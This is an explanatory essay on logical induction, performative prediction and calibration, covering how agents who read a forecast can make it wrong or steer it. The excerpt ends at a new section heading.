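# Can a logical inductor or other predictor be manipulated by agents who act on its predictions?

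## What a logical inductor is and how a reasoner could influence it

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined the idea and constructed the first example. Some of the statements concern what a computer program will output, so a logical inductor also predicts the behaviour of programs. Some of those programs may be able to look up its probabilities and act on them. A program or person that can do this (a "reasoner" from here on) might act to make the forecast wrong or to push it towards a convenient value. The same problem arises for human forecasters and ordinary statistical models whenever the people they forecast can read the forecast.

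### Uncertainty about a known computation

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opens by asking for the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth, even though the definition of pi fixes the answer. They are uncertain only because they lack the computing time to work it out.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an observer who knows the algorithm a computer runs but is unsure of its output. If the observer is unsure because a coin toss that nobody saw set the input, only looking will help. But the observer may also know the input and still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. This is logical uncertainty, which the observer can resolve by thinking more, without observing anything.

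Ordinary probability theory doesn't let a reasoner who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of pi assign a probability of one tenth to its being a 7. One of the theory's rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, because a true mathematical statement follows from anything. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument forces the probability down to 0.

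Dropping the rule also leaves the reasoner open to exploitation. According to the Dutch book argument, the usual defence of probability theory, someone who breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookie can already construct such a set by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Complete safety from Dutch books therefore requires knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, which no program can do. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) concludes that there is still no computable probability function over the sentences of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that tracks their logical structure in a natural way.

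Logical induction avoids this problem with weaker requirements. It replaces the single perfect probability function with a sequence of imperfect ones that improve, and it protects the reasoner only against bookies with limited computing time.

### Sentences as shares

Each day the inductor posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. One share of a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75 per cent. The inductor must fill any buy or sell order at the posted price.

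A logical inductor receives proved sentences from the deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

The other side of the market consists of traders, which are programs that receive the day number n and run in time polynomial in n (for example, n² or n³ steps). Each day, a trader outputs a rule that determines how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a function of all prices so far, including that day's. The rule may combine prices and fixed fractions using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and a safe form of division. For example, a simple trader can make money without any information about what a sentence φ means by comparing the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buying the cheaper and selling the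 more expensive in an amount equal to the gap.

To say whether a trader is beating the market, one has to value its holdings while most sentences are still unsettled. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with "worlds". A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it remains possible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true. Write Tᵢ for the shares and cash the trader exchanged on day i, and W(…) for the value of a set of holdings in world W. Now collect the numbers

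{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n any day, W any world still possible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this collection is bounded below and unbounded above. This means that the trader's losses never exceed some fixed sum in any world not yet ruled out, while its possible gains have no limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any market that meets this criterion.

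Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 dollars. From then on, every share it holds is worth a dollar and each new one adds 50 cents of profit, so its profit grows without limit and the market fails the criterion.

A less obvious case involves two sentences φ and ψ, neither provable, where "φ or ψ" is provable. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending 5 dollars. Once the deductive process delivers "φ or ψ", every remaining world makes at least one of the two true, so the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars. The trader has made a profit even though neither sentence will ever be settled. This is why the definition values holdings using worlds instead of paying out only on proof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes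 that if a market paid only on proof, its prices would reflect provability, whereas using worlds allows even unprovable sentences to have probabilities above zero.

The criterion is strong because some trader could keep profiting from any regularity that a fast program could spot and that the prices kept failing to reflect. But it forbids only unlimited losses by the market. Traders place finite orders, so a market can meet the criterion even if its prices are absurd on any finite number of days.

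### How the algorithm finds each day's prices

Today's orders depend on today's prices, and the inductor has to choose those prices so that the orders make no money. This might be impossible if a small change in price could make orders jump. For example, a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. It would trade at every price, and it would always profit on a paradoxical sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents.

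The definition requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. As Oscar Cunningham explains in a comment on Yuan's post, this means a trader can't switch sides abruptly at 60 per cent and has to do it gradually over some small interval around that price. One can also read the requirement as saying that traders see prices only to a finite precision, so a small enough change in price makes almost no difference to their orders.

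Continuity is enough to guarantee a workable price, as an example with one sentence and one trader shows. Suppose the trader orders (0.6 − p)/2 shares at price p, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. An adjustment rule adds the order to the price, counting sales as negative, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. In this example, the adjusted price is 0.3 + p/2. Plotted against p, it starts at 0.3, above the diagonal where the adjusted and original prices are equal, and ends at 0.8, below the diagonal. Any continuous curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it must cross it somewhere. This one crosses at p = 0.6, where the trader orders nothing.

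Such a crossing is a fixed point, meaning that the output equals the input. A curve with a jump can get from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it, as happens with the trader that flips at 50 cents. If the only fixed point is at the edge, where the trader still wants to buy at a price of 1, the trader can't profit, because it would be paying a dollar for something worth at most a dollar. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a fixed point as long as there are no jumps.

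The version for a single sentence predates logical induction by about a decade. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer set a forecaster against a sceptic who announces a continuous betting rule before each forecast. The forecaster picks a probability at which the rule bets nothing. If the rule bets on the event at every probability, the forecast is 1, and if it always bets against, the forecast is 0. The sceptic's capital then never grows. In their experiments, halving the interval ten times located the forecast to within about a thousandth. The result holds however the outcomes are produced, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the forecast. This is encouraging for anyone worried about manipulation, but the forecaster is protected only against the betting rule it has been shown.

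A logical inductor must prevent every efficient trader from exploiting it, so Garrabrant and colleagues pool the traders. Their algorithm lists all programs paired with all polynomial time limits, which covers every efficient trader, and on day n it admits the first n. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than its budget in any world still possible. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b) in the pool. The algorithm then searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the pool gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The search always ends because a fixed point exists and fractions close enough to it meet this limit.

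This works because the pool gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars over all days, which adds up to 1 dollar. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too, and that copy's gains would still be unlimited after being scaled down by a fixed weight. All the other copies together can lose at most 2 dollars, so the pool's gains would also be unlimited, which contradicts the 1-dollar limit.

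The price search depends only on what the pool of traders would order, not on whether any sentence is true. Proved theorems enter the construction through the traders' budgets. Each theorem rules out some worlds, and traders who bet on those worlds have less left to bet with. (A trader can also run the theorem prover itself, as far as its time allows.) Today's price therefore reflects which traders still have money to bet with, given the record of theorems proved so far, and anyone who can influence that record has a way to influence the price.

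The order of moves also matters, because the side that can compute the other's moves wins. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows that for any fixed trading program, one can compute a price path on which every position it takes loses money. Conversely, if a program generates prices that move at every step, one can use that program to write a trader that profits at every step. A logical inductor has access to the traders' rules before it sets prices, and the traders have too little time to run the inductor's program. The guarantee does not cover a reasoner with more time than those traders have.

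### Limits of the guarantee

The criterion's guarantees all concern the long run. For example, if a fast program can write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even when the proofs take far longer than n days to find. This result doesn't give a day by which the price will be close to 1.

No program can compute, for every provable sentence, a date after which its price stays close to 1. Suppose one could, for any threshold below 1, such as 0.99, compute a deadline after which a provable sentence's price stays above that threshold. Then one could test whether any sentence is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a day past some deadline on which the price is not above the threshold. One of the searches would always finish, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles strictly below 1. But this is impossible, because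 no program can decide provability for all sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and call the runtime "abysmal". The algorithm finds patterns by going through all fast programs, and there is no way to direct it at a question of interest. They compare logical induction, which is computable, to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting observations that has been useful as a theoretical standard even though no computer can run it in full.

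Any claim that a logical inductor resists manipulation therefore concerns an endless series of encounters, and implies nothing about a single encounter or the first thousand.

### An action as a logical fact

A deterministic program with known source code and a known input has exactly one output, and "this program outputs 1 on this input" is a sentence of arithmetic. If the program is an agent and the output is its choice, that choice is a logical fact, like a digit of pi. The deductive process can eventually confirm it by running the code, and until then the inductor assigns it a probability.

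Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies this to programs that read each other's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Earlier designs cooperate only if they find a proof, within a limited search, that the opponent will cooperate. A logical inductor can assign a degree of confidence to the sentence "the opponent cooperates" while the search is still running.

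A logical inductor can make accurate forecasts about a computation long before the computation finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program whose successive runs take ever longer and always output 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. The inductor comes to give a price near 1 to "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" by day n at the latest, however long the nth run takes.

An agent can also act on the inductor's prices, because the inductor is computable and the agent's source code can include it. The agent can compute today's price for a sentence about its own action, then choose based on that price. Arithmetic can express all of this, including sentences about the inductor's own prices. The action is still a logical fact, but it now depends on the inductor's forecast of it.

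This assumes that the agent has enough time to compute the price before it acts, and that its inputs are known. Computing the price with this algorithm takes a great deal of time. If the agent responds to a camera or a coin toss, there is again ordinary uncertainty about the world, although the framework can include observations as true-or-false statements alongside the mathematical ones.

### Channels of influence

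The most direct way to influence a predictor is to act on its forecast. The reasoner follows a reaction function, a rule that says what it will do for each forecast it might see. It can therefore change the chance of the action without giving the predictor false information or tampering with it. We can use the picture with the diagonal again, this time with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance of the action on the vertical. Where the curve meets the diagonal, the forecast equals the chance it produces, and from here on "fixed point" means such a forecast. This differs from the fixed point in the price search, which always exists because the definition requires traders to be continuous. The reasoner need not be continuous, and if its behaviour flips at 50 per cent, there may be no forecast that matches the chance it produces.

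A reasoner can also choose which sentences to give the predictor and in what order, even if all of them are true. The existence theorem covers any computable deductive process whose sets only grow, whatever order the sentences are added in, and the probability assigned to each sentence still converges. Before it converges, the order may affect it a good deal.

A third way to influence the predictor is to bet in its market. The logical induction criterion guarantees that no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, but it counts only money made inside the market. It doesn't rule out a trader who accepts a loss of 10 dollars to move a price on which somebody else will base a decision worth a thousand. This can happen in any prediction market with real participants, but not quite in the algorithm as published, because its traders are simulated programs with preset weights and no outsider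 can join.

Last, a reasoner may feed the predictor false sentences or alter the machine it runs on. The theorems no longer apply if this makes the inductor's axioms inconsistent or its computations incorrect.

### Wrong and steered

Through these channels, a reasoner can make a predictor wrong, meaning that its forecasts do not match what happens. A reasoner can also steer a predictor by determining which of several forecasts it gives, when each would match what happens if given.

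- **Wrong:** A driver takes the bridge whenever the forecast puts the chance of that below 50 per cent, and otherwise takes the tunnel. After a forecast of 30 per cent the driver is on the bridge, after 70 per cent in the tunnel.
- **Steered:** Another driver takes the bridge whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or more, so that 0 and 100 per cent would both come true. By taking the bridge for the first few weeks whatever the forecast, this driver gets the predictor to settle on 100.

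The first driver is a version of an old construction by the statistician Philip Dawid, which Vovk and colleagues discuss. In it, the outcome is always the opposite of what the forecast favours. Anyone who keeps a sufficiently precise record of forecasts and outcomes will notice a problem. With the second driver, the record is perfect after those first weeks, so checking its accuracy won't reveal a problem.

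The logical induction criterion has the same limitation. If the price is near 1 and the driver takes the bridge, a share costs about a dollar and pays a dollar. If the price is near 0 and the driver takes the tunnel, a share costs almost nothing and pays nothing. No trader can keep making significant profits in either case, so the criterion allows the inductor to end up with either.

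## Published forecasts that people react to

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast can act in ways that make it false. In the usual example, an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a low price, growers read the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never comes. In 1954, Herbert Simon replied with an argument about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied with a more general one. They argued that a forecaster who knows how readers will react can still publish a figure that comes true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that they proved such a figure exists but gave no efficient way to find it.

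### One forecast and a known reaction

Suppose that candidate A would get 0.55 of the vote if the published forecast were 0.50, and that A's share falls by 0.3 for each unit the forecast rises. (Some of A's supporters may stay at home when victory looks safe.) The reaction function is

g(p) = 0.55 − 0.3 × (p − 0.50) = 0.70 − 0.3p.

If a forecaster publishes 0.55, A gets 0.535. The forecast comes true only at the fixed point, where p = 0.70 − 0.3p, so p = 0.70/1.3, or about 0.538.

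The forecaster could also reach this figure by repeatedly correcting a first guess on paper, going from 0.55 to 0.535, then 0.5395, then 0.538. This works only because voters react mildly. If A's share fell by 1.5 units for each unit the forecast rose, the same corrections would go from 0.55 to 0.475, then 0.5875, then 0.419, and swing ever wider, even though a forecast of 0.52 would still come true. In that case the forecaster would have to solve the equation, which requires knowing the reaction function.

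Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a fixed point exists if the forecast quantity has finite lower and upper limits and the reaction function is continuous between them. For a single quantity, this is the same argument about a curve crossing the diagonal that guarantees that suitable prices exist for a logical inductor. They also thought the forecaster could know the reaction function, because anyone able to make a correct private forecast must already understand how people form expectations and act on them.

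An election forecaster may find it hard to know how voters will react to a forecast. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe a "bandwagon" effect, in which voters move towards the party leading in the polls, and an "underdog" effect, in which they move towards the trailing one. They note that published studies disagree about how strong each effect is. Suppose the forecaster assumes the underdog effect above, but A's share instead rises by 0.3 for each unit the forecast is above 0.5. The forecast of 0.538 then produces a share of 0.562, so it misses by 2.3 points. Publishing 0.55, with no compensation for voters' reactions, would have missed by only 1.5 points.

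Harel (2026) collects objections to the continuity assumption in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so a forecast of 0.538 cannot come true. Newspapers also round their figures, so voters react to 54 per cent rather than 53.8. These objections seem minor to me in practice, because a large electorate makes the steps tiny, and a published forecast of 54 per cent in the example leads to a share of 53.8. Harel's shopping example is more serious. If many customers refuse to pay 40 dollars for something they would buy at 39.99, demand jumps at that price, and the reaction function can jump across the diagonal without touching it.

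Harel also argues that some reactions are impossible to know in advance. Suppose a physicist forecasts, correctly given existing technology, that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a way to deflect the asteroid. Nobody could have written down that reaction function beforehand without already having the invention.

Some readers may want the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show their coin first. They accepted that correct public forecasts are then impossible, but wrote that the case "does not seem to be empirically important". Harel disagrees, and describes a government economist who sets the price at which growers sell their wheat. The growers lose money this year if they grow less than the economist forecast, but the shortfall makes the official price look too low,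 which may get them a higher one next year. Harel admits that such cases would be hard to verify, since firms would hide what they were doing.

A forecaster who must answer yes or no is worse off, because there is no intermediate figure to publish. Michael (2015), in *Introspective Forecasting*, studies a forecaster who announces a single label, such as "rain" or "dry", before nature settles the outcome. With two labels there are four possible reactions: always rain, always dry, whatever the forecaster announced, or the opposite. Only the last has no fixed point, meaning that neither label comes true if announced. Michael proves that the highest achievable accuracy equals the share of cases in which the reaction has a fixed point. If the reaction is to do the opposite in one case in ten, no forecaster can exceed 90 per cent accuracy.

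### A bloc that announces its reaction

A forecaster who compensates for voters' reactions has to treat those reactions as fixed, so voters can choose their reactions to influence the forecast. Suppose a bloc with 5 per cent of the votes normally splits evenly between A and B. Everyone else contributes 0.675 − 0.3p to A's share, and the bloc adds 0.025, which gives the total of 0.70 − 0.3p above. The bloc then announces how it will vote, and the forecaster believes it.

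| The bloc's announcement | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|
| Four-fifths of us will vote for A, whatever the forecast | 0.55 |
| We will all vote for A if the forecast is at least 0.54, and otherwise all for B | 0.519 and 0.558 |
| We will all vote for B if the forecast is at least 0.54, and otherwise all for A | None |

The first announcement moves the correct forecast from 0.538 to 0.55. If a television debate admits only candidates forecast to get at least 0.55, the bloc has got A into the debate. The forecaster publishes 0.55 and A gets 0.55, so the forecast is accurate even though the bloc steered it.

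To do this, the bloc has to shift real votes to A. Giving A four-fifths of its votes instead of half adds 1.5 points to A's share, but the forecast rises by only 1.2 because other voters react against it. With a bandwagon effect of the same size, the forecast would rise by 2.1. The bloc could also bluff by making the announcement and then splitting evenly as usual. A would get 0.535 after a forecast of 0.55, so the forecaster would be wrong, and A would be in the debate without the bloc having shifted any votes.

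With the second announcement, two forecasts nearly four points apart would each be correct if published, and the forecaster can't determine which to publish from the reaction function alone. With the third announcement, every forecast misses by more than two points.

### An opponent who sees every forecast

A forecaster who publishes every day might be able to learn from the record of past forecasts and outcomes instead of knowing in advance how people will react. One standard for judging that record is calibration, which means, for example, that the event should happen on about 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast.

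In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2017) describe an opponent who controls the event and makes it happen exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The first driver from the previous section is such an opponent, and the event is the driver taking the bridge. Any forecast below 0.5 misses by more than 0.5 because the event happens, and any forecast of 0.5 or above misses by at least 0.5 because it doesn't.

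The record as a whole is no better. On the days with any one forecast, the event happens either every time or never, so its frequency is always at least half away from the forecast. In symbols, let cₜ be the forecast on day t, and let āₜ be the frequency of the event among all days with that same forecast. The calibration score after T days is

K = (1/T) × Σₜ |āₜ − cₜ|.

This opponent keeps K at 0.5 or above forever.

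If the forecaster uses a deterministic method, the opponent doesn't need to see the forecast. It can run the method on the past record to work out today's forecast, then do the opposite. Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic method is calibrated against every possible sequence of outcomes.

Foster and Vohra found a way around this in 1998. Their forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, and the opponent has to act without seeing the draw. They proved that this forecaster can be calibrated whatever the opponent does.

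*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple method of this kind. For each forecast it has used, the forecaster tracks the excess, which is the number of times the event happened minus the number the forecast implied. Suppose it forecasts rain in multiples of 0.1. It has said 0.4 on 20 days, 11 of them rainy, so the excess is 11 − 8 = 3. It has said 0.5 on 30 days, 9 of them rainy, so the excess is 9 − 15 = −6. Today it says 0.4 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3, so the two excesses cancel on average (2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 6 = 0).

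The forecaster tries to keep the sum of the squared excesses small. That sum rises by an average of 0.72 if it rains today and 0.59 if it stays dry, so the opponent gains little from either choice. But an opponent who sees the draw first can make it rain after a forecast of 0.4 and keep it dry after 0.5, which raises the sum by 4.72 on average. A refined version of the method keeps the long-run calibration error to half the gap between adjacent forecasts, or 0.05 here, but only if the opponent chooses the weather before seeing the draw.

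Publishing a forecast removes that protection, because people see the random draw before they act. The 1998 result therefore helps a forecaster whose opponent commits at the same moment, but not the election forecaster or a predictor whose output the reasoner can look up.

### Pooling nearby forecasts

Foster and Hart's solution is to change the score. Ordinary calibration treats days with a forecast of 0.49 as entirely separate from days with a forecast of 0.51, although hardly anyone would act differently on the two. Smooth calibration pools days with nearly equal forecasts. It uses a weight Λ(c′, c), which is 1 when two forecasts are equal and shrinks as they move apart. One choice is

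Λ(c′, c) = max(0, 1 − |c′ − c|/δ),

which reaches zero at a distance of δ. Write aₛ for the outcome on day s, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For each day t, the smoothed outcome and the smoothed forecast are weighted averages over all days s:

āₜ^Λ = Σₛ Λ(cₛ, cₜ) aₛ / Σₛ Λ(cₛ, cₜ)

cₜ^Λ = Σₛ Λ(cₛ, cₜ) cₛ / Σₛ Λ(cₛ, cₜ).

The smooth calibration score is the average distance between them:

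K^Λ = (1/T) × Σₜ |āₜ^Λ − cₜ^Λ|.

Against the do-the-opposite opponent, a forecaster who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 misses by 0.51 every time, because the event happens whenever the forecast is 0.49 and never when it is 0.51. The ordinary score is therefore 0.51. With pooling at δ = 0.1, each forecast counts towards the other with weight 0.8, since they are 0.02 apart. On a 0.49 day, the smoothed outcome is 1/1.8, or 0.556, and the smoothed forecast is 0.499. The difference is 0.057, and it is the same on a 0.51 day, so the smooth score is 0.057. Alternating between 0.499 and 0.501 would reduce it to 0.005.

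With δ = 0.04, the score for forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.17. With δ = 0.02, pooling has no effect and the score is 0.51 again. But once δ is fixed, the forecaster can always choose two forecasts close enough together for pooling to take effect.

Foster and Hart prove that for any tolerance ε and any limit on how steeply the weights change, there is a forecasting method and a number of days after which the smooth score stays at or below ε against every opponent. The method is deterministic, so there is no hidden random draw for anyone to discover. It can also work using only a fixed number of the most recent days. The logical induction criterion, by contrast, sets no date by which prices must be good.

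*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains how a forecaster can achieve this by correcting its past errors. The method is defensive forecasting, developed by Vovk and colleagues, in which a sceptic bets that past errors will continue. For each candidate forecast p, the forecaster adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to days when its forecast was close to p. It then picks a p at which this total is zero, or forecasts 0 or 1 if there is none, so that today's error can't reinforce the past ones.

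None of this requires knowing anything about the future. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting", and they suggest that we should be less impressed by good calibration records. Up to June 2019, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given about 108,000 events a 10 per cent chance, and 9 per cent of them happened. Foster and Hart claim only that calibration on yes-or-no events is easy to achieve, not that the site was consciously balancing its past errors.

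The remaining error per forecast shrinks slowly. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, describe a deterministic method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues whose forecasts over T rounds are never further than 2√T + 1 in total from a perfectly calibrated set. After 10,000 rounds, that total is at most 201, or about 0.02 per forecast. Ji and Gu prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. They also construct an opponent that forces the total smooth calibration error over T rounds to average at least 9√T/155, or about 6 after 10,000 rounds.

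An opponent who tosses fair coins is not enough for this proof, because a forecaster can cancel the random excess of heads or tails by leaning its forecasts slightly, and so keep its smooth calibration error far below √T. Ji and Gu's opponent instead makes the event more likely when it has happened more often than forecast. The forecaster can then reduce the excess only with high forecasts that exceed even this raised probability, and those forecasts increase its smooth calibration error. If the excess reaches √T/3 anyway, the opponent makes the event happen in every remaining round, and the forecaster can never bring the excess down.

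### Repeated forecasts and fixed points

The do-the-opposite opponent is an extreme case because a small change in the forecast can abruptly change its reaction. Foster and Hart also consider someone who reacts to every forecast by the same continuous rule g. A smoothly calibrated forecaster facing such a person must make most of its forecasts close to fixed points of g.

To see why, suppose the electorate in the election example voted every week, always with g(p) = 0.70 − 0.3p. A forecast of 0.50 gives a share of 0.55, so it is 0.05 too low. Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 are also too low, so their errors don't cancel when pooled with the error at 0.50. The error changes sign only at the fixed point, about 0.538. A forecaster that kept forecasting 0.50 would therefore have a bad smooth score, and one with a good score must make most of its forecasts near 0.538. The error is 1.3 times the distance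 from the fixed point, so an error of 0.013 corresponds to a forecast within 0.01 of it. The forecaster doesn't need to learn that the slope is −0.3 to get there.

Smooth calibration keeps the forecaster from being wrong in this setting, but an agent can still steer it. If g has several fixed points, the theorem allows any of them, so the second driver from the previous section can get the forecaster to settle on 100 per cent. That driver's reaction jumps, but a steep continuous version also has fixed points at 0 and 1.

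How useful smoothly calibrated forecasts are depends on how people use them. Foster and Hart argue that giving up ordinary calibration does little harm, because people whose decisions change gradually with the forecast need only its approximate value. Someone who is nearly indifferent between taking an umbrella and leaving it might as well toss a coin. This is reasonable if the chance of rain is close to the forecast, but the alternating forecaster above gives 0.49 on days when it always rains and 0.51 on days when it never does. A traveller who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 0.5 gets wet every rainy day and carries the umbrella every dry one. Tossing a coin would be better, since it would be right half the time. Anyone who knows the opponent's rule can predict the weather perfectly from the forecast.

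### Learning without knowing the reaction

Perdomo uses these day-by-day guarantees to give a general answer to Morgenstern that applies beyond elections. For each person, the forecaster sees some features x, such as a pupil's past marks, and publishes a forecast p. The chance of the outcome y can depend on x and p in any way, even discontinuously. Perdomo mentions schools where counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose forecast falls below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can change what happens to the pupil.

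Perdomo judges forecasts by a family of tests. A test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, which weights the errors. The forecaster passes it to within ε if

|E[c(x, p) × (y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where E means the average over people, forecasts and outcomes. The test that always equals 1 checks only that the forecasts are right on average, which is what Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani asked for. A test that equals 1 for girls and 0 for boys checks the average error among girls.

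To learn, the forecaster publishes n forecasts one after another, using an error-correcting method like the one above and observing each outcome. This leaves it with n forecasting rules, one from each round. For every later person, it picks one of these rules at random. If the family contains m tests, all continuous in p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error on every test is at most

√(m/n) + 4 × √((ln m + ln(1/δ))/n).

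Here δ is the chance of failure, not the pooling distance. With 100 tests, a 1 per cent chance of failure and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.22, which is too loose to be very useful. It falls to 0.022 with a million rounds.

The first term comes from the error-correcting method, and holds even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. The second covers the step from the learning rounds to later people. It assumes that people keep reacting in the same way, that each person reacts only to their own forecast, and that publishing forecasts doesn't change the mix of people. A bloc that behaved differently after the learning rounds would break the guarantee. The guarantee is also of little use to someone forecasting a single election, who has no earlier rounds with the same electorate to learn from.

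During training, Michael's forecaster announces labels at random and records what follows, as in a clinical trial, so that it can work out which announcements come true. Perdomo's forecaster never estimates the reaction function. Its forecasts pass the tests, but it can't predict what would have happened after a different forecast.

### Which tests a forecaster can pass

Perdomo's result does not require people's reactions to be continuous, but the explicit bound above requires the tests to be continuous in the forecast. That requirement matters against the do-the-opposite opponent. If a forecaster says 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, the error is +0.51 in the first case and −0.51 in the second.

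The constant test gives an average error of 0. The test c(p) = p gives (0.49 × 0.51 − 0.51 × 0.51)/2, or about −0.005. Any other test that changes gradually with p also gives the two forecasts nearly equal weight, so their errors almost cancel. Moving the two forecasts closer together brings the average error as close to 0 as desired.

Suppose a test multiplies each error by 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and by −1 otherwise. When the forecast is below 0.5, the event happens, so the error is greater than 0.5 and the test leaves it unchanged. When the forecast is 0.5 or above, the event doesn't happen, so the error is −0.5 or lower and the test makes it positive. Every result is therefore at least 0.5, and no forecaster can bring the average below that, however much data it has and whether or not it randomises.

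*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) says Perdomo showed that forecasts can always match frequencies across many subgroups when people react to them. This is right for subgroups that depend only on people's features, since the tests can be discontinuous in those features. It doesn't extend to groups such as "everyone with a forecast below 0.5", which a counsellor using that threshold would care about, because the tests must vary continuously with the forecast. The same restriction keeps traders from exploiting a logical inductor, since their trades must vary continuously with the price.

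### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Even when a forecaster passes all the continuous tests, its forecasts may be useless. Perdomo proves this with an example in which there are no features, and the chance of the event is

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

In this example, people nearly fulfil whatever forecast they see. A forecast of 0.2 leads to a chance of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 to a chance of 0.89. But no single forecast is exactly right, because the resulting chance drops from above the forecast to below it at 0.5, without ever equalling it.

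A forecaster can still come arbitrarily close to passing every continuous test by choosing at random between 0.5 and a number just above it. The chance of the event is 0.51 after a forecast of 0.5 and about 0.49 after the slightly higher one. The two errors cancel as before, and they cancel more completely when the two forecasts are closer together.

The event now happens about half the time, and the forecast is always about one half. It therefore explains none of the variance in the outcomes, meaning that it does nothing to separate the cases where the event happens from those where it doesn't. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome is about 0.25. If the forecaster always said 0 instead, the event would happen 1 per cent of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01. Always saying 1 would give 0.01 as well. The calibrated forecaster has an error 25 times larger,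 and about as large as any forecast can produce in this example. (Always saying 0.49 gives 0.2501.)

Nobody could discover this from the forecaster's record. Perdomo proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster who passes a suitable family of tests is "performatively stable" relative to a chosen set of alternative rules, meaning that none of those rules, which see only people's features, would have had a noticeably smaller squared error on the outcomes that actually occurred. In the example, those outcomes are close to fair coin tosses, so no fixed forecast could have done better on them. A different forecast would have achieved the better results by causing different outcomes.

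*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, discusses Perdomo's result alongside a similar one by Oesterheld and colleagues, who found that forecasts can be exactly right and still score arbitrarily badly under scoring rules, which reward forecasters for accuracy. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* makes a related point about prediction sets, which list the outcomes a forecaster considers likely enough to include. When every forecast is about one half, a set that must contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time has to include both "yes" and "no".

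Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to use its influence over outcomes, not just match them. In the example, this would mean forecasting 0 or 1. These forecasts are equally accurate, but the event almost never happens after a forecast of 0 and almost always happens after a forecast of 1. If the event is a pupil dropping out of school, accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 0.

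## A program that does the opposite of what is predicted

A program runs once a day and outputs either "left" or "right". On day n it computes the logical inductor's day-n price for the sentence "this program outputs left on day n". If the price is below 0.5, the program outputs left, and otherwise it outputs right. Foster and Hart's opponent followed the same rule, but here the opponent is a program, so its choice is a logical fact that the inductor can reason about.

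Like that opponent, the program makes the forecast miss by at least 0.5 every day. A logical inductor's price still converges to a sensible value, 0.5. If the program uses a different threshold p, the price converges to p.

The program can therefore serve as a homemade biased coin. To go left about 80 per cent of the time without any source of randomness, it looks up the forecast of its own action and goes left only if that forecast is below 0.8. (Agents that pursue a goal can use such a coin to decide when to experiment.)

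### A sentence about its own price

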